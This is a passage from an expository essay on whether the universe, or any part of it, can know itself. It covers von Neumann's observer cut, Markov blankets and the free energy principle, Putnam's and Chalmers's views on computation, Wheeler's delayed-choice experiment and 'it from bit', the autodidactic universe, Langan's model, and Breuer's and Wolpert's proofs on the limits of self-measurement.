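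Pattee takes his main argument from the mathematician John von Neumann. To predict how a system S will behave, a physicist needs to know its state at some moment, which she gets from a measuring device M. But M is made of matter too, so she could treat S and M as one larger system and apply the laws of physics to it. She would then need a second device to measure the state of the larger system, then a third, and so on. *The Physics of Symbols Evolved Before Consciousness* (Pattee, 2015) explains that this regress ends only when someone decides where to put the cut between the system being measured and the device measuring it. Von Neumann thought the cut was necessary but could go almost anywhere, including inside the observer's body.

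Pattee (2001), in *The Physics of Symbols*, infers that describing S and M as a single system loses M's function as a measuring device. The description would still be complete as physics, and would include the fact that the mercury in a thermometer rises as the room warms. But because the correlation runs both ways, the description would not show that the mercury is a record of the air rather than the reverse. Pattee calls the cut between S and M "an epistemic necessity, not an ontological condition", meaning that people need it to talk about knowledge but it does not divide nature into two kinds of stuff.

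Pattee places the first cut in the living cell. The laws of physics don't favour any particular sequence of letters in a gene, just as they don't favour any particular sentence in a notebook, so the sequence can act as a record. The cell reads this record by building proteins from it, and some of those proteins do the reading. In a passage quoted in *Life and Reference*, Pattee says that a true observer must construct its own measuring device and use the results to survive, and that a cell is the simplest example. *Life and Reference* objects that this makes it very difficult to see how life could have started, which Pattee himself calls a chicken-and-egg problem. The requirement is also probably too strict for knowledge, since someone who reads a shop-bought thermometer still knows the temperature.

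The argument about the cut between observer and observed is a stronger objection to the claim that the universe knows itself than the argument about cells. *Building the Observer into the System* (Fields, 2014) defines the universe as the largest closed system, which contains every observer and everything observed. Observation requires interaction, and a closed system interacts with nothing else, so no one can observe the universe as a whole. Any observer and its environment together make up the universe. One can move the cut outwards, so that the observer includes the telescope, then the observatory and then the Earth. But if the observer includes everything, there is nothing left for it to observe.

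If the universe instead observes itself, as Spencer Brown supposed, the cut has to lie somewhere inside it.

### Markov blankets

Some theorists believe that nature draws such lines itself. A bacterium has an inside, an outside and a membrane between them. Write μ for the states inside, η for the states outside and b for the states of the boundary. The boundary is a Markov blanket if

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b).

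This means once you know the state of the boundary, learning about the inside tells you nothing more about the outside. The two can still be strongly correlated. The chemistry inside a bacterium may change whenever sugar is nearby, but this correlation passes entirely through the boundary. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) discusses a bacterium whose boundary also includes its flagella, the tails it swims with. Theorists therefore divide the boundary into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside.

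The neuroscientist Karl Friston built a general theory of such systems, known as the free energy principle. According to Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, wherever there is a Markov blanket, one can match the average state of the inside with the average state of the outside, given the boundary. The inner states can then be read as an estimate, q, of what is going on outside. The theory's central quantity is

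F = D[ q(η) ‖ p(η | b, μ) ] − log p(b, μ).

The first term measures how far the estimate is from the correct probabilities and is never negative. The second is large when the system is in a state that is unusual for it, such as when a fish is out of water. A system that keeps F low therefore behaves as if it held fairly accurate beliefs about its surroundings and acted to stay in its usual states.

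Ramstead and colleagues call these estimates beliefs and think that, given the mathematics, no one can object. Yet they also say that anything coupled to another thing holds a model of it "in the following very trivial sense", namely that the first thing's states can serve as estimates of the second's. Sunlight heats the moon rock's surface, which heats its interior, so if the surface acts as a blanket, the interior holds "beliefs" about the sun in this trivial sense.

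*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, argues that the theory wrongly treats a modelling tool as a real thing. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets to simplify calculations with networks of variables. If a doctor's model links smoking, lung disease and coughing, she can use the blanket around one variable to work out which others she can ignore. The blanket is part of the model, and another model of the same patient might have a different one. The paper calls this a Pearl blanket. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and the world. The paper allows that such boundaries may exist, but argues that the success of the mathematics does not show that they do. Showing that would take further philosophical premises, and the conclusion would depend mostly on them.

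Ramstead and colleagues reply that they do not confuse the map with what it describes. They say their theory is a scientist's map of things that behave like maps, and that the scientist need not assume those things literally make inferences. This answers the charge of confusion, but only by limiting the theory to what a system looks like, and a rock that looks as if it had beliefs may have none. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) suggests a continuum between blankets as useful tools and blankets as real boundaries.

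It is also unclear how common the blankets are. Friston's followers usually assume that one exists wherever the inside and outside have no direct connection. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) tests this in two standard models of systems driven away from equilibrium, as all living things are, and finds that the lack of a direct connection does not guarantee a blanket.

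### A universe with no outside

The universe has no outer boundary of this kind. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) defines the blanket of a set of variables as the smallest set that makes them independent of everything else. If the variables describe the entire universe, there is nothing else, so the smallest such set is empty. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) associates blankets with open systems, which exchange matter, energy or information with their surroundings, and the universe has no surroundings.

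Ramstead and colleagues go further and say that something would not exist if its states could not be told apart from everything else. Taken literally, this would mean that the universe does not exist, much as Gabriel's argument about domains would. The claim is more plausible as a definition of what their theory counts as a thing.

The obvious reply is that a universe can contain blankets. *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems* (2021) divides a system into two parts, A and B, separated by a screen that acts as the blanket. The interaction is symmetrical, so each part senses what the other does. Ramstead and colleagues also hold that a thing's environment models the thing. One could then say that each half of the universe has beliefs about the other, and that together these beliefs cover the whole universe.

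However, on this view the rain has beliefs about the woman watching it from her window, which suggests that these "beliefs" are closer to correlations. Even if both halves did know something, they would be two knowers, like the engineer and the walker before they talked about the bridge.

Another reply is to put the boundary at the edge of the region we can observe. *The physical meaning of the holographic principle* (2022) says that its framework applies in principle at every scale, from molecules to the cosmos. But the universe may well extend beyond that edge, and an observer in a distant galaxy would have a different edge. A mind with such a boundary would belong to a region centred on one observer, and the universe would contain a great many such regions.

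Cosmopsychists can also deny that a mind needs a Markov blanket. The free energy principle describes how a system keeps track of what lies outside it, and a universal experience would have nothing outside it to track. This position is consistent, and nothing about Markov blankets refutes it. But the free energy principle then gives cosmopsychism no support, and anyone who also says the universe has knowledge still has to explain what would make its states right or wrong.

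### Rocks, walls and computation

Perhaps the universe knows things because it computes them. On a simple definition, a physical system implements a computation if one can match its states with the computation's states so that both go through the same steps.

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this is far too easy. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A, B in four minutes. The moon rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so call its states in those minutes r1, r2, r3 and r4. Let A mean "r1 or r3" and B mean "r2 or r4". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, so it has run the program. The same method works for any sequence of states. Putnam concluded that if having a mind were just a matter of running the right program, every rock would have every kind of mind.

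John Searle made a similar point in 1990 about the wall behind him. He argued that it contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must have the same structure as the word processor WordStar, and that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that a brain runs. He concluded that something is a computer only in relation to someone who interprets it as one.

Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a system implements a computation only if it would also have done the right thing in situations that never arose. A pocket calculator that displays 5 when Anna types 2 + 3 would have displayed 6 if she had typed 2 + 4. Putnam's matching covers only the four states that the rock actually went through and doesn't determine what it would have done otherwise.

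This is not quite enough. Chalmers admits that a rock could still run any program that takes no input, provided that one part of it changed as regularly as a clock and another could stay in many different positions, like a dial. He therefore also requires the separate parts of a computation to match separate parts of the system. A calculator stores the 2 and the 3 in different places, and each affects the result in the right way. A wall is extremely unlikely to meet this condition for WordStar. Walls and rocks still implement some very simple computations, but that is harmless.

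Wolpert's definition of a knower needs a similar repair. Mathematically, a knower's setting and output can be any features of the world's history. Suppose a pebble can lie to the left or right of the moon rock. Let "left" be the question "Is it light?" and "right" the question "Is it dark?" Then let the output be "yes" if the rock is hot with the pebble on the left, or cold with the pebble on the right, and "no" otherwise. Since the rock is hot in the light and cold in the dark, every answer is correct, and the rock and pebble meet the formal definition. But the answer exists only in the description, because the pebble's position and the rock's temperature don't together bring about any single state, such as a lamp lighting up for "yes".

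Under Putnam's loose standard for computation, the universe runs every program short enough to fit into its history. Those programs would include one for a mind that is right about everything and one for a mind that is always wrong, so the fact that the universe computes would be no reason to think it knows anything.

Under Chalmers's standard, the claim has some content. The universe receives no outside input, but it would have developed differently from a different starting state, in ways that the laws of physics determine or at least make probable. It therefore implements a computation that matches its own physics step by step. In this sense a thrown stone also computes its own path, but it does not know where it will land. A more sophisticated computation would not necessarily produce experience either. Defenders of integrated information theory, for example, deny that running the right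 program is enough for consciousness.

The universe also contains real questions and answers. If Ben asks how far away a certain galaxy is and an astronomer answers correctly, both the question and the answer are states of the universe. But they are equally states of everything in the universe except Jupiter. If Jupiter had never existed, but the astronomer and her telescope had, she would have given Ben the same answer.

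## Theories in which the universe observes, learns or describes itself

Measuring the distance to a galaxy doesn't change the galaxy, but some theories give observation, or something like it, a much larger role. In one, observers help give the universe a definite past. In others, the universe learns its own laws, or reality is a language that reads and writes itself. For each theory, it helps to ask what does the knowing, what it knows, where it keeps the record, and what observation would count against the theory.

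### The delayed-choice experiment

The American physicist John Wheeler (1911–2008) thought that quantum physics had done away with the observer who merely watches. His main example, which Wheeler (1983), in *Law Without Law*, describes at length, sends photons, the particles of light, one at a time through this apparatus:

1. A half-silvered mirror lets half the light through and reflects the rest, so light can take either of two routes, A and B.
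2. Ordinary mirrors steer the two routes so that they cross.
3. Beyond the crossing, counter 1 stands at the end of route A and counter 2 at the end of route B.
4. The experimenter can put a second half-silvered mirror at the crossing or leave it out.

Without the second mirror, each photon sets off only one counter, which suggests that it took one route. Nobody can predict which counter it will be, but out of a million photons, each counter registers about half a million, give or take 500. With the second mirror in place and the routes equally long, counter 1 never fires and counter 2 registers every photon, which suggests that each photon took both routes.

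Physicists calculate these results with amplitudes, which are numbers whose squared size gives a probability. Passing through a half-silvered mirror multiplies a photon's amplitude by 1/√2, and bouncing off it multiplies the amplitude by i/√2, where i is the square root of −1. Suppose that light on route A passed through the first mirror and light on route B bounced off it. With the second mirror in place, light can reach each counter by both routes, and the amplitudes add:

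counter 1: (1/√2)(1/√2) + (i/√2)(i/√2) = ½ − ½ = 0

counter 2: (1/√2)(i/√2) + (i/√2)(1/√2) = i/2 + i/2 = i

The probabilities are therefore 0 and 1. Without the second mirror, only one route leads to each counter, so each amplitude has size 1/√2 and each probability is ½.

Wheeler's new idea was to delay the choice, so that the experimenter puts the second mirror in or takes it out after the photon has passed the first one. O'Grady notes in *Extending Wheeler's Participatory Universe* that physicists ran the experiment in nearly Wheeler's form in 2007, and that another team used satellites to extend it over thousands of kilometres in 2017. The results agreed with quantum mechanics.

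Wheeler also imagined a version on the scale of the cosmos. Astronomers see two images of a certain quasar, a very bright and distant object, because the gravity of a galaxy in between bends its light towards Earth by two routes. The routes may be 50,000 light years apart where they pass the galaxy. An astronomer could bring the two beams together through optical fibres, then decide whether to put in the final mirror. The photon would have passed the galaxy billions of years before that decision.

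Wheeler thought it was wrong to say that the photon had a route at all, because "no elementary phenomenon is a phenomenon until it is a registered (observed) phenomenon." He called it a loose way of speaking to say that the astronomer decides what the photon did long before she was born. He went on to claim that the past exists only as it is recorded in the present.

The experiment does not establish that claim. In the calculation, the photon's state after the first mirror is the same whatever the experimenter does later, and the second mirror affects only what happens at the crossing. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics also predict the same results without making the past depend on the present. In pilot-wave theory, for example, a wave takes both routes while a particle takes only one. The experiment does count against the picture in which light consists only of little balls, each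 following one route.

### "It from bit" and the self-excited circuit

Wheeler explained his view of reality with a party game. A man leaves the room while his friends choose a word, then tries to guess it by asking up to twenty yes-or-no questions. One evening the friends secretly agree not to choose a word. Each can answer as he likes, as long as he has some word in mind that fits all the answers so far. The answers come more and more slowly. Finally the man asks whether the word is "cloud", and everyone laughs and says yes.

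The man's questions and his friends' answers together produced the word, although he had assumed it existed before he started asking. If he had asked different questions, he would have ended up with a different word. Wheeler thought the position and momentum of an electron are like this. The experimenter chooses what to measure and has no control over the result, but the results have to be consistent with one another.

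Wheeler later made the stronger claim that every "it", including particles, fields and even spacetime, owes its existence to the answers that measuring equipment gives to yes-or-no questions. He called this idea "it from bit". In one of his examples, a physicist measures a magnetic field by shining light of a chosen frequency on an atom. A counter clicks if the light knocks out an electron, which depends on the strength of the field. By repeating the test many times at slightly different frequencies, she can work out the strength as precisely as she likes. This explains how she learns about the field, but it gives no reason to think that the clicks brought the field into existence.

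Another example was the area A of a black hole's horizon, the boundary from within which nothing can escape:

A = 4 ln 2 × (ħG/c³) × N

Here ħ, G and c are constants of nature, and ln 2 is about 0.69. N is the number of bits, or answers to yes-or-no questions, needed to tell which of 2ᴺ possible arrangements of matter and fields formed the black hole. This link between geometry and information is remarkable. However, nobody has asked those N questions, and the black hole looks the same from outside whatever the answers are. Since the formula connects area with information that nobody has, it is odd evidence that area comes from acts of observation.

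Wheeler thought that the universe might be a "self-excited circuit". He drew it as a large letter U that starts thin, for the early universe, and thickens as the universe grows. At the other end is an eye looking back across the gap to the beginning. The universe produces observers, and their observations give it what he called tangible reality, including a definite past. He compared reality to a few iron posts of observation with a papier-mâché of imagination and theory between them.

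The obvious problem is that observers need a past that can produce them. If stars, planets and animals had to exist before anyone could observe, the past was apparently definite enough without observers. Physicists had explained matter by molecules, molecules by atoms, atoms by smaller particles and particles by fields, and Wheeler accepted the loop because he saw no other way to end the series. But a series can also end with something that has no further explanation. Wheeler himself wrote in 1983 that physicists were about as far as they could be from knowing whether acts of observation are the foundation of everything.

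### Whether the observer has to be conscious

In 1983, Wheeler warned that consciousness "has nothing whatsoever to do with the quantum process". An observation, he wrote, requires only an irreversible act of amplification, in which a tiny event has a large and lasting effect, as when a photon blackens a grain in a photographic film. Many readers have nevertheless assumed that his observers must be conscious. Scientific American's *Do Our Questions Create the World?* describes his participatory universe as requiring "the act of observation--and thus consciousness itself".

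Wheeler did not always hold this view, and Jaeger (2023), in *On Wheeler's Quantum Circuit*, traces how it changed. In a paper for a 1974 conference, Wheeler suggested that a result is guaranteed to be permanent only once it has registered in someone's consciousness. In 1986 he considered a crystal on the far side of the moon that is hit by a proton from space and gives off ten million photons, which scatter into space unseen. This is plainly an act of amplification, but Wheeler held that such an event has no special status unless a community of communicating observers uses it to establish meaning. By the late 1990s he had dropped that requirement too. He now thought that a measurement did not need a person, an animal or even a man-made instrument, and that a piece of mica could make one by keeping a trace of a particle.

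In an interview for Web of Stories, Wheeler recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner used to ask what "irreversible" means, and conceded that it is a matter of degree. A trace that has lasted a thousand years might still disappear. So if a phenomenon becomes real only once its record is permanent, there may be no exact moment when it becomes real.

Wheeler's account of the observer therefore changed over time, but neither version makes the whole universe the observer. In his last view, the observer may be a piece of mica, and the record is the trace in it. The mica carries information about a particle but cannot use it to answer a question, so it does not know anything. In his 1986 view, the observers are people, who do know things and keep their records in notebooks and photographs. But it is then hard to see why the flash on the moon should be any less real because they missed it.

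Jaeger makes a more basic objection. A measurement can give a definite value to a property of a particle, such as its spin, but the particle must exist before anyone can measure it. So even if measurements settle which properties things have, it does not follow that they create those things. Jaeger allows a possible exception for the number of particles in a quantum field, which may become definite only when someone measures it, though the field would still have existed beforehand.

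Jaeger also accuses Wheeler of confusing how people learn about the world with how the world comes to be. A historian who finds a book describing Caesar's clothes learns their colour but doesn't give them one. Wheeler could reply that photons, unlike clothes, are not ordinary objects, and he made a similar distinction himself. In one second, a visitor walking through a gallery receives about 50,000 photons from a dab of paint, and a random variation of about 224 either way makes no difference to what the visitor sees. Wheeler accepted that with so many photons, observing hardly affects the paint. This answers the charge that he thought the moon vanishes when nobody looks, but it makes it harder to argue from single photons to a universe built by observers.

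Delayed-choice experiments could have counted against quantum mechanics, but they cannot distinguish Wheeler's theory from other interpretations that predict the same results. Wheeler suggested two further tests. The first was to derive quantum theory from the requirement that everything must be able to come from nothing. The second was to compare the number of yes-or-no observations needed to make up the universe with the number that will ever be made, both of which someone might one day calculate. In *World as system self-synthesized by quantum networking*, he admits that observers have made very few so far and looks to the future for more. Until somebody can calculate both numbers, no observation counts against the theory.

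### O'Grady's proposal about the oldest light

In 2025, Gregory O'Grady of the University of Auckland proposed that evidence for Wheeler's universe may already exist in the cosmic microwave background. This is the oldest light that astronomers can detect, and it has been travelling for about 13.8 billion years. It is nearly the same in every direction, with slight variations in temperature that mostly agree with the standard theory of cosmology. O'Grady is interested in three apparent exceptions:

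- The two broadest patterns of variation, apart from the one caused by our own motion, seem to line up with each other, with the plane of the Earth's orbit and with the sun's motion through space. Some studies put the probability of this happening by chance at about 0.1% or less.
- Points more than about 60 degrees apart in the sky show almost no correlation in temperature, which is less than the standard theory predicts.
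- The sky looks slightly different ahead of us and behind us because we are moving. A recent survey of distant radio galaxies found this effect to be about four times larger than the microwave background implies.

The alignment is especially strange because the light set out about nine billion years before the solar system formed. O'Grady suggests that each photon's history stays undefined until a detector registers it. The map of the sky would then depend partly on the detector's position and motion. An observer in the Andromeda galaxy would find a pattern lined up with her own surroundings, so Earth would not be special. He also suggests that the correlations are missing because a single detector cannot make widely separated directions definite.

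The evidence is weak, even if all three anomalies are real. They could have other causes, such as instrument errors, light from nearer sources or some unknown feature of the early universe. The figure of 0.1% is also hard to interpret, because a map of the whole sky contains a huge number of possible patterns, and some will look unlikely to anyone who notices them first and calculates the odds afterwards. O'Grady accepts that the significance of the anomalies is disputed, and that his case would be weaker if they turned out to be errors.

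The proposal also goes well beyond the delayed-choice experiment. In that experiment, the experimenter chooses what to measure, but quantum mechanics fixes the odds of each result. The experiment gives no evidence that a detector's position or motion aligns the results with its surroundings. O'Grady gives no equations for this effect, so nobody can check whether it would produce an alignment of the right size and direction. If the map follows the detector's motion, one might expect it to change during the year as the Earth travels round the sun. A precise prediction of that change would make the idea much easier to test.

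Another difficulty is that the light had already interacted with a great deal of matter before it set out. Physicists generally think these interactions left so many traces in the surroundings that the light's history was effectively settled. O'Grady accepts that the interactions took place but denies that they count as measurements, because they left no lasting large-scale record. He leaves a more exact definition of measurement for later work. But Jaeger reports that Wheeler eventually counted even the clumping of matter as a measurement if a quantum event had triggered it. By that standard, the early universe could have recorded its own history long before there were telescopes.

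In this theory, the observer is the detector, which stores a map of temperatures in different parts of the sky. O'Grady's proposed effect does not depend on the astronomers who study the map, although they may understand it and the detector does not.

### The autodidactic universe

Alexander, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) suggest in *The Autodidactic Universe* that the universe might teach itself its own laws. They start by asking why the laws of physics are as they are. Many physicists once hoped that only one set of laws would be consistent, but research on quantum gravity now points to a vast number of consistent sets. If laws can change, their history may explain how the present ones came about, as it does for species of animals.

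In the paper's definition, a system learns when it changes its internal processes to make better use of the energy flowing through or near it, in pursuit of a goal, which is usually to go on existing. The definition does not mention experience or understanding. A species of moth can learn by natural selection to be black like the trees it rests on, although no moth knows that its wings are black. Learning also requires something that stores the effects of the past and gives them an unusually strong influence on the future. The paper calls this a "consequencer", and its examples include a gene, a bit in a computer and the feedback loop in a thermostat.

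What the paper actually demonstrates is a mathematical correspondence. It starts with matrices, which are square tables of numbers. In one simple model, the whole physical law is that a very large matrix M must satisfy

M² = 0.

Unlike an ordinary number, a matrix can have a square of zero without being zero itself. One example is the two-by-two matrix with a 1 in the top right corner and zeros everywhere else. The equation therefore has many solutions. Small changes around different solutions behave like different physical theories, including versions of general relativity and of the theories that describe the other forces. Moving from one solution to another is therefore like changing the laws of physics.

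Matrices also describe artificial neural networks. A simple network has a layer of numbers that receives the input and a hidden layer connected to it. A matrix of weights records how strongly each number in one layer affects each number in the other, and the network learns by adjusting the weights. Alexander and colleagues match the input layer, the hidden layer and the weights to three fields in a version of general relativity devised by Jerzy Plebański. Their procedure starts with guesses for the input layer and the weights, and calculates the hidden layer from them. It then repeatedly recalculates all three in turn until they stop changing, at which point they satisfy the equations of gravity.

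The paper also designs a network with three layers in a loop. In the matching physical theory there are three matrices, A, B and C, and at each step new ones replace them:

A′ = BC − CB, B′ = CA − AC, C′ = AB − BA

The weights of the network follow the same rule, with an extra term that depends on the numbers in its layers. The correspondence is fairly detailed, but the paper stresses that it is not an equivalence. The physical theories are complete only when the matrices become infinitely large, and nobody has defined the networks in that case. The networks also learn by heating and cooling, and the paper does not yet identify what would correspond to this in the history of the universe.

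Even a perfect correspondence would not show that the universe learns. A mass bouncing on a spring and a current in a simple circuit obey the same equation, but the spring contains no electricity. In the gravity example, the repeated calculation finds fields that fit the equations. An ordinary neural network adjusts its weights to get better at a task, such as recognising faces, but it is unclear what task the gravitational field would be getting better at. The paper tests several possible rules, such as following precedent or becoming as varied as possible, in small computer simulations. These show that such rules can be written down and run, but they do not show that nature uses them.

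The definition of learning raises a further problem because it involves a system that makes use of its surroundings, and the universe has none. One could reply that the laws do the learning and that everything else in the universe is their environment. The laws would then learn how to be laws of a certain kind, and the record of what they learn would have to be somewhere in the state of the universe. The paper leaves open whether that record is in the whole state or only a part.

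Evidence that the laws had changed in a way that depended on their own history would support the theory. But Alexander and colleagues say the laws are now either fixed or changing too slowly for anyone to have noticed, so failing to find a change would not refute the theory. They call their results "tiny, baby steps" towards these hypotheses. A universe that learned in their sense would not necessarily know its laws, just as the moth does not know the colour of its wings.

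### A history of things that learn

*The Universe Learning Itself* (Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues, 2025) has a similar title but makes a very different claim. It traces the history of the universe from the Big Bang through galaxies, planets, living things and brains to human culture and machine learning. The basic laws of physics may stay the same throughout, but the kinds of system that exist change, and so do the kinds of description that suit them. An astronomer can predict a planet's movements without following each of its atoms, and a biologist can describe a rabbit population without mentioning gravity.

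On their account, a learning process compresses data from its environment into some internal structure and uses that structure to predict or control what happens next. This makes it clear where the records are. Natural selection stores information about past environments in genes, animals store it in the connections between their brain cells, and scientists store it in theories. A machine-learning program stores it in its weights, which it adjusts step by step to reduce its errors.

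By this definition, most of the universe has never learned anything. Singh and colleagues find the same mathematical pattern almost everywhere, in which a system settles into a limited range of states called an attractor. Gas collapses into galaxies, climates settle down, and a program in training approaches a state with few errors. But a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl has also reached an attractor, and it has not learned where the bottom is. The shared pattern makes it easier to tell the history as a single story, but it does not make the early parts a kind of learning.

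The paper acknowledges that it offers no new model of any of these systems and does not claim to predict anything across all scales. New evidence could change the account of how galaxies or brains formed, but it would hardly count against telling their histories together. The paper also leaves open whether systems that can model themselves are a common result of cosmic history or a rare accident. In its account, the universe learns about itself through particular parts that appeared late in its history, which is probably what Sagan meant.

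### Langan's self-processing language

Christopher Langan, an independent American thinker known for his very high scores on intelligence tests, makes a much stronger claim. In *The Cognitive-Theoretic Model of the Universe* (2002), he describes reality as a "Self-Configuring Self-Processing Language". The paper draws on Wheeler's participatory universe and uses a great deal of terminology of its own. In plainer words, its central argument runs roughly as follows:

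1. Reality includes everything real enough to affect it, so nothing outside reality can explain it or give it its laws.
2. Reality must therefore contain its own explanation and apply its own laws.
3. Two things can differ only if they have something in common that relates them. Mind and the physical world must therefore share a common structure.
4. That structure is like a language, with laws as its grammar and physical states as its expressions. Since nothing outside could read or write this language, it reads and writes itself.
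5. So everything real is both information and something that processes information, and reality as a whole is a kind of mind.

The first step is close to a definition, and many people would accept it. The second is less secure, because the laws might have no explanation. The third is also less secure, because sharing a property with something mental does not make a thing mental. A toothache and a teacup both exist in time, but the teacup is not mental. The fourth is open to the objection that a crystal's parts are arranged according to strict rules, yet the arrangement has no meaning. The last step treats any lawful change as information processing, so even a thrown stone would qualify.

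Jessica Taylor, who has worked on the theory of artificial intelligence, published a partial summary and review of the model in 2024. She found many worthwhile ideas in the paper, especially in its first part. She saw it as the starting point for a very ambitious philosophical programme, but thought it drew out few of the programme's implications.

When asked for testable predictions, Langan replies that the model is not meant to predict specific physical effects. He presents it as an extension of logic, and nobody expects logic to predict the result of an experiment. This is a fair defence of a purely logical theory, but such a theory has to rely on its proofs, and Langan does not prove the steps from a shared structure to a language and from a language to a mind. He also says the model helps explain why the expansion of the universe is accelerating. To the extent that it explains a physical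 fact, it is reasonable to ask what astronomers would have seen if the model were false.

In Langan's theory, reality is the knower, the thing known and the record. This makes it the most literal of these accounts of a self-knowing universe, but it leaves no room for error. A weather forecast can be wrong because it is separate from the weather. If reality is identical with its description of itself, the description must match. But that match is not enough for knowledge, since a stone also matches itself perfectly without knowing anything about stones.

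## Proofs that no part of the universe can know all of it

A universe could know itself in a more ordinary way than in Langan's theory if some part of it, such as an enormous computer, held a complete and correct record of everything, including the record itself. Several physicists and philosophers have proved that this is impossible under certain assumptions. A universe of ten bits, each 0 or 1, is enough to show why.

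This universe has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. Suppose nine of the bits make up an observer's record, and assume generously that the observer knows all nine. The record has 2⁹ = 512 possible states. If it reads 011010011, the tenth bit may still be 0 or 1, so the record fits two states of the universe and the observer cannot tell which is actual. The same is true of the other 511 possible records.

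If the observer copied the tenth bit into the ninth, the two would match and the observer would know all ten. But copying would also erase the ninth bit's old value, so pairs of different states would become the same state. The basic laws of physics are usually thought to rule this out, at least if quantum measurement is left aside, because different states of a closed system never evolve into the same state. If the observer swapped the two bits instead, it would know the tenth bit's old value but not its new one.

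### Breuer's theorem

Thomas Breuer proved a general version of this result in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2002) explains, Breuer considers an apparatus that tries to measure the state of a larger system containing it. For each state the apparatus might end up in, he asks which states of the whole are compatible with it. In outline, the argument is as follows:

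1. The apparatus is a proper part of the whole, so at least two states of the whole differ only outside the apparatus.
2. What the apparatus records depends only on its own state.
3. The apparatus is in the same state in both cases, so its record is the same in both.
4. The apparatus therefore cannot distinguish all the present states of the whole.

For the first step to hold, the apparatus must be smaller than the whole, and something outside it must also be able to differ while the apparatus stays exactly as it is.

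The argument does not depend on forces, computing power or how the apparatus gets its information, so it holds for both classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects how they change. A faster computer would not help, because it too would be in the same state in both cases.

In a quantum example, if one electron of an entangled pair were a very simple observer, nothing in it could record whether the pair's state had a plus or minus sign. Breuer concludes that no observer can measure all the quantum correlations between itself and an outside system, although a second apparatus that observed both could. Breuer (1996), in *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements*, adds that an apparatus cannot determine whether it and the object it is measuring are jointly in a superposition. It may systematically register a superposition as an ordinary case in which one of several alternatives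 has happened.

Breuer's argument would hold even if measurements disturbed nothing, although people often explain limits like these by saying that a measurement disturbs what it measures. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, notes that in classical physics this disturbance could in principle be as small as one likes, for instance if a very light pendulum were used to observe a very heavy one. In quantum physics, the disturbance sets a real limit, because the observer and the object must exchange at least one quantum.

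### Questions about one's own answer

Wolpert reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, using his model of a knower as a device with a setting and an output. Let u be a complete possible history of the universe. X(u) is the question that the device considers in that history, and Y(u) is its answer, +1 for yes or −1 for no. Let Γ(u) be some quantity, such as the colour of the sky. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, it has a setting x such that

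whenever X(u) = x, Y(u) = +1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

This puts into symbols the main condition that Bob had to meet to know the colour of the sky over Greenwich.

Now let Γ be the device's own answer. The device would need a setting for the question "Is your answer no?" at which it says yes exactly when its answer is no. In symbols,

Y(u) = −Y(u).

Neither +1 nor −1 satisfies this equation, so every device has at least one quantity that it cannot infer.

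Wolpert shows how to turn this apparent trick with words into a question about the physical world. Suppose that a forecasting office answers yes-or-no questions on a screen at eleven o'clock, in a universe whose laws are deterministic and never merge different states. N is the set of all states the universe could be in at noon if the screen showed "yes" at eleven. At nine o'clock, someone asks the office whether the universe will be outside N at noon. If the office answers yes, the universe will be in N, and if it answers no, the universe will be outside N. Either answer is wrong, although the question concerns only the state of the universe at noon.

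The French scientist Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object, and could therefore predict the whole future. Wolpert concludes that no universe could contain such an intellect, even if its laws were perfectly regular. Giving the intellect unlimited computing power, or even telling it the correct answer in advance, would not help. Adding a second intellect to cover the gaps in the first would not help either, because the two together would count as one device with a single final answer.

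This limit matters less for everyday self-knowledge than it may seem. If someone asks Ben "Will you answer no to this question?", he cannot give a correct yes-or-no answer, but a moment later he knows what he said. In Wolpert's terms, Ben's later report is the output of another device, which has its own unanswerable question, but Ben can still know each of his answers once he has given it.

A second result is that two distinguishable devices cannot each infer the other. Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if any setting of one can occur together with any setting of the other. Suppose someone asks Anna whether Ben is about to say yes, and at the same moment asks Ben whether Anna is about to say no. Anna is right only if her answer matches Ben's, and Ben is right only if his answer differs from Anna's, so they cannot both be right.

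This rules out only guaranteed correctness. Wolpert shows that Anna and Ben can both be right almost all the time if the awkward pair of questions rarely comes up. If two separate coin tosses instead decide whether each is asked "Is the other's answer yes?" or "Is the other's answer no?", exactly one of them must be wrong in two of the four combinations. If they share these errors equally, each can be right at most three times out of four.

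Wolpert also defines a more demanding ability, called strong inference. One device strongly infers another if it can put the other in any of its settings and, at the same time, correctly answer any yes-or-no question about the other's reply. No two devices can strongly infer each other. If they have finitely many settings, this can be proved by counting. For each setting of the second device, the first needs at least two of its own, one for "Is the reply yes?" and one for "Is the reply no?" The first therefore has at least twice as many settings as the second, so the second has too few to strongly infer the first.

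A universe can therefore contain at most one device that strongly infers all the others, which Wolpert half-jokingly calls a "monotheism theorem". The theorem does not show that any universe contains such a device. Even this device could not infer its own answer, and it might be able to infer each of the others but not all of them at once. Wolpert shows that it would need infinitely many settings. He also counts the same device a moment later as a copy, so it could hold its position for only one moment.

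Wolpert stresses that none of this depends on the particular laws of physics. He also does not need to assume, as Breuer does, that the knower is a proper part of the universe, since a device's setting and output can be features of the whole. So even a universe that answered questions as a whole would be unable to infer its own answer.

### Adding a part that watches the rest

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, prove that adding a part to monitor itself never gives a system a complete representation of itself. Their theorem covers any finite physical system that is not entangled with its surroundings and so has a state of its own. Such a system can learn about its surroundings only through a boundary that carries a limited number of bits.

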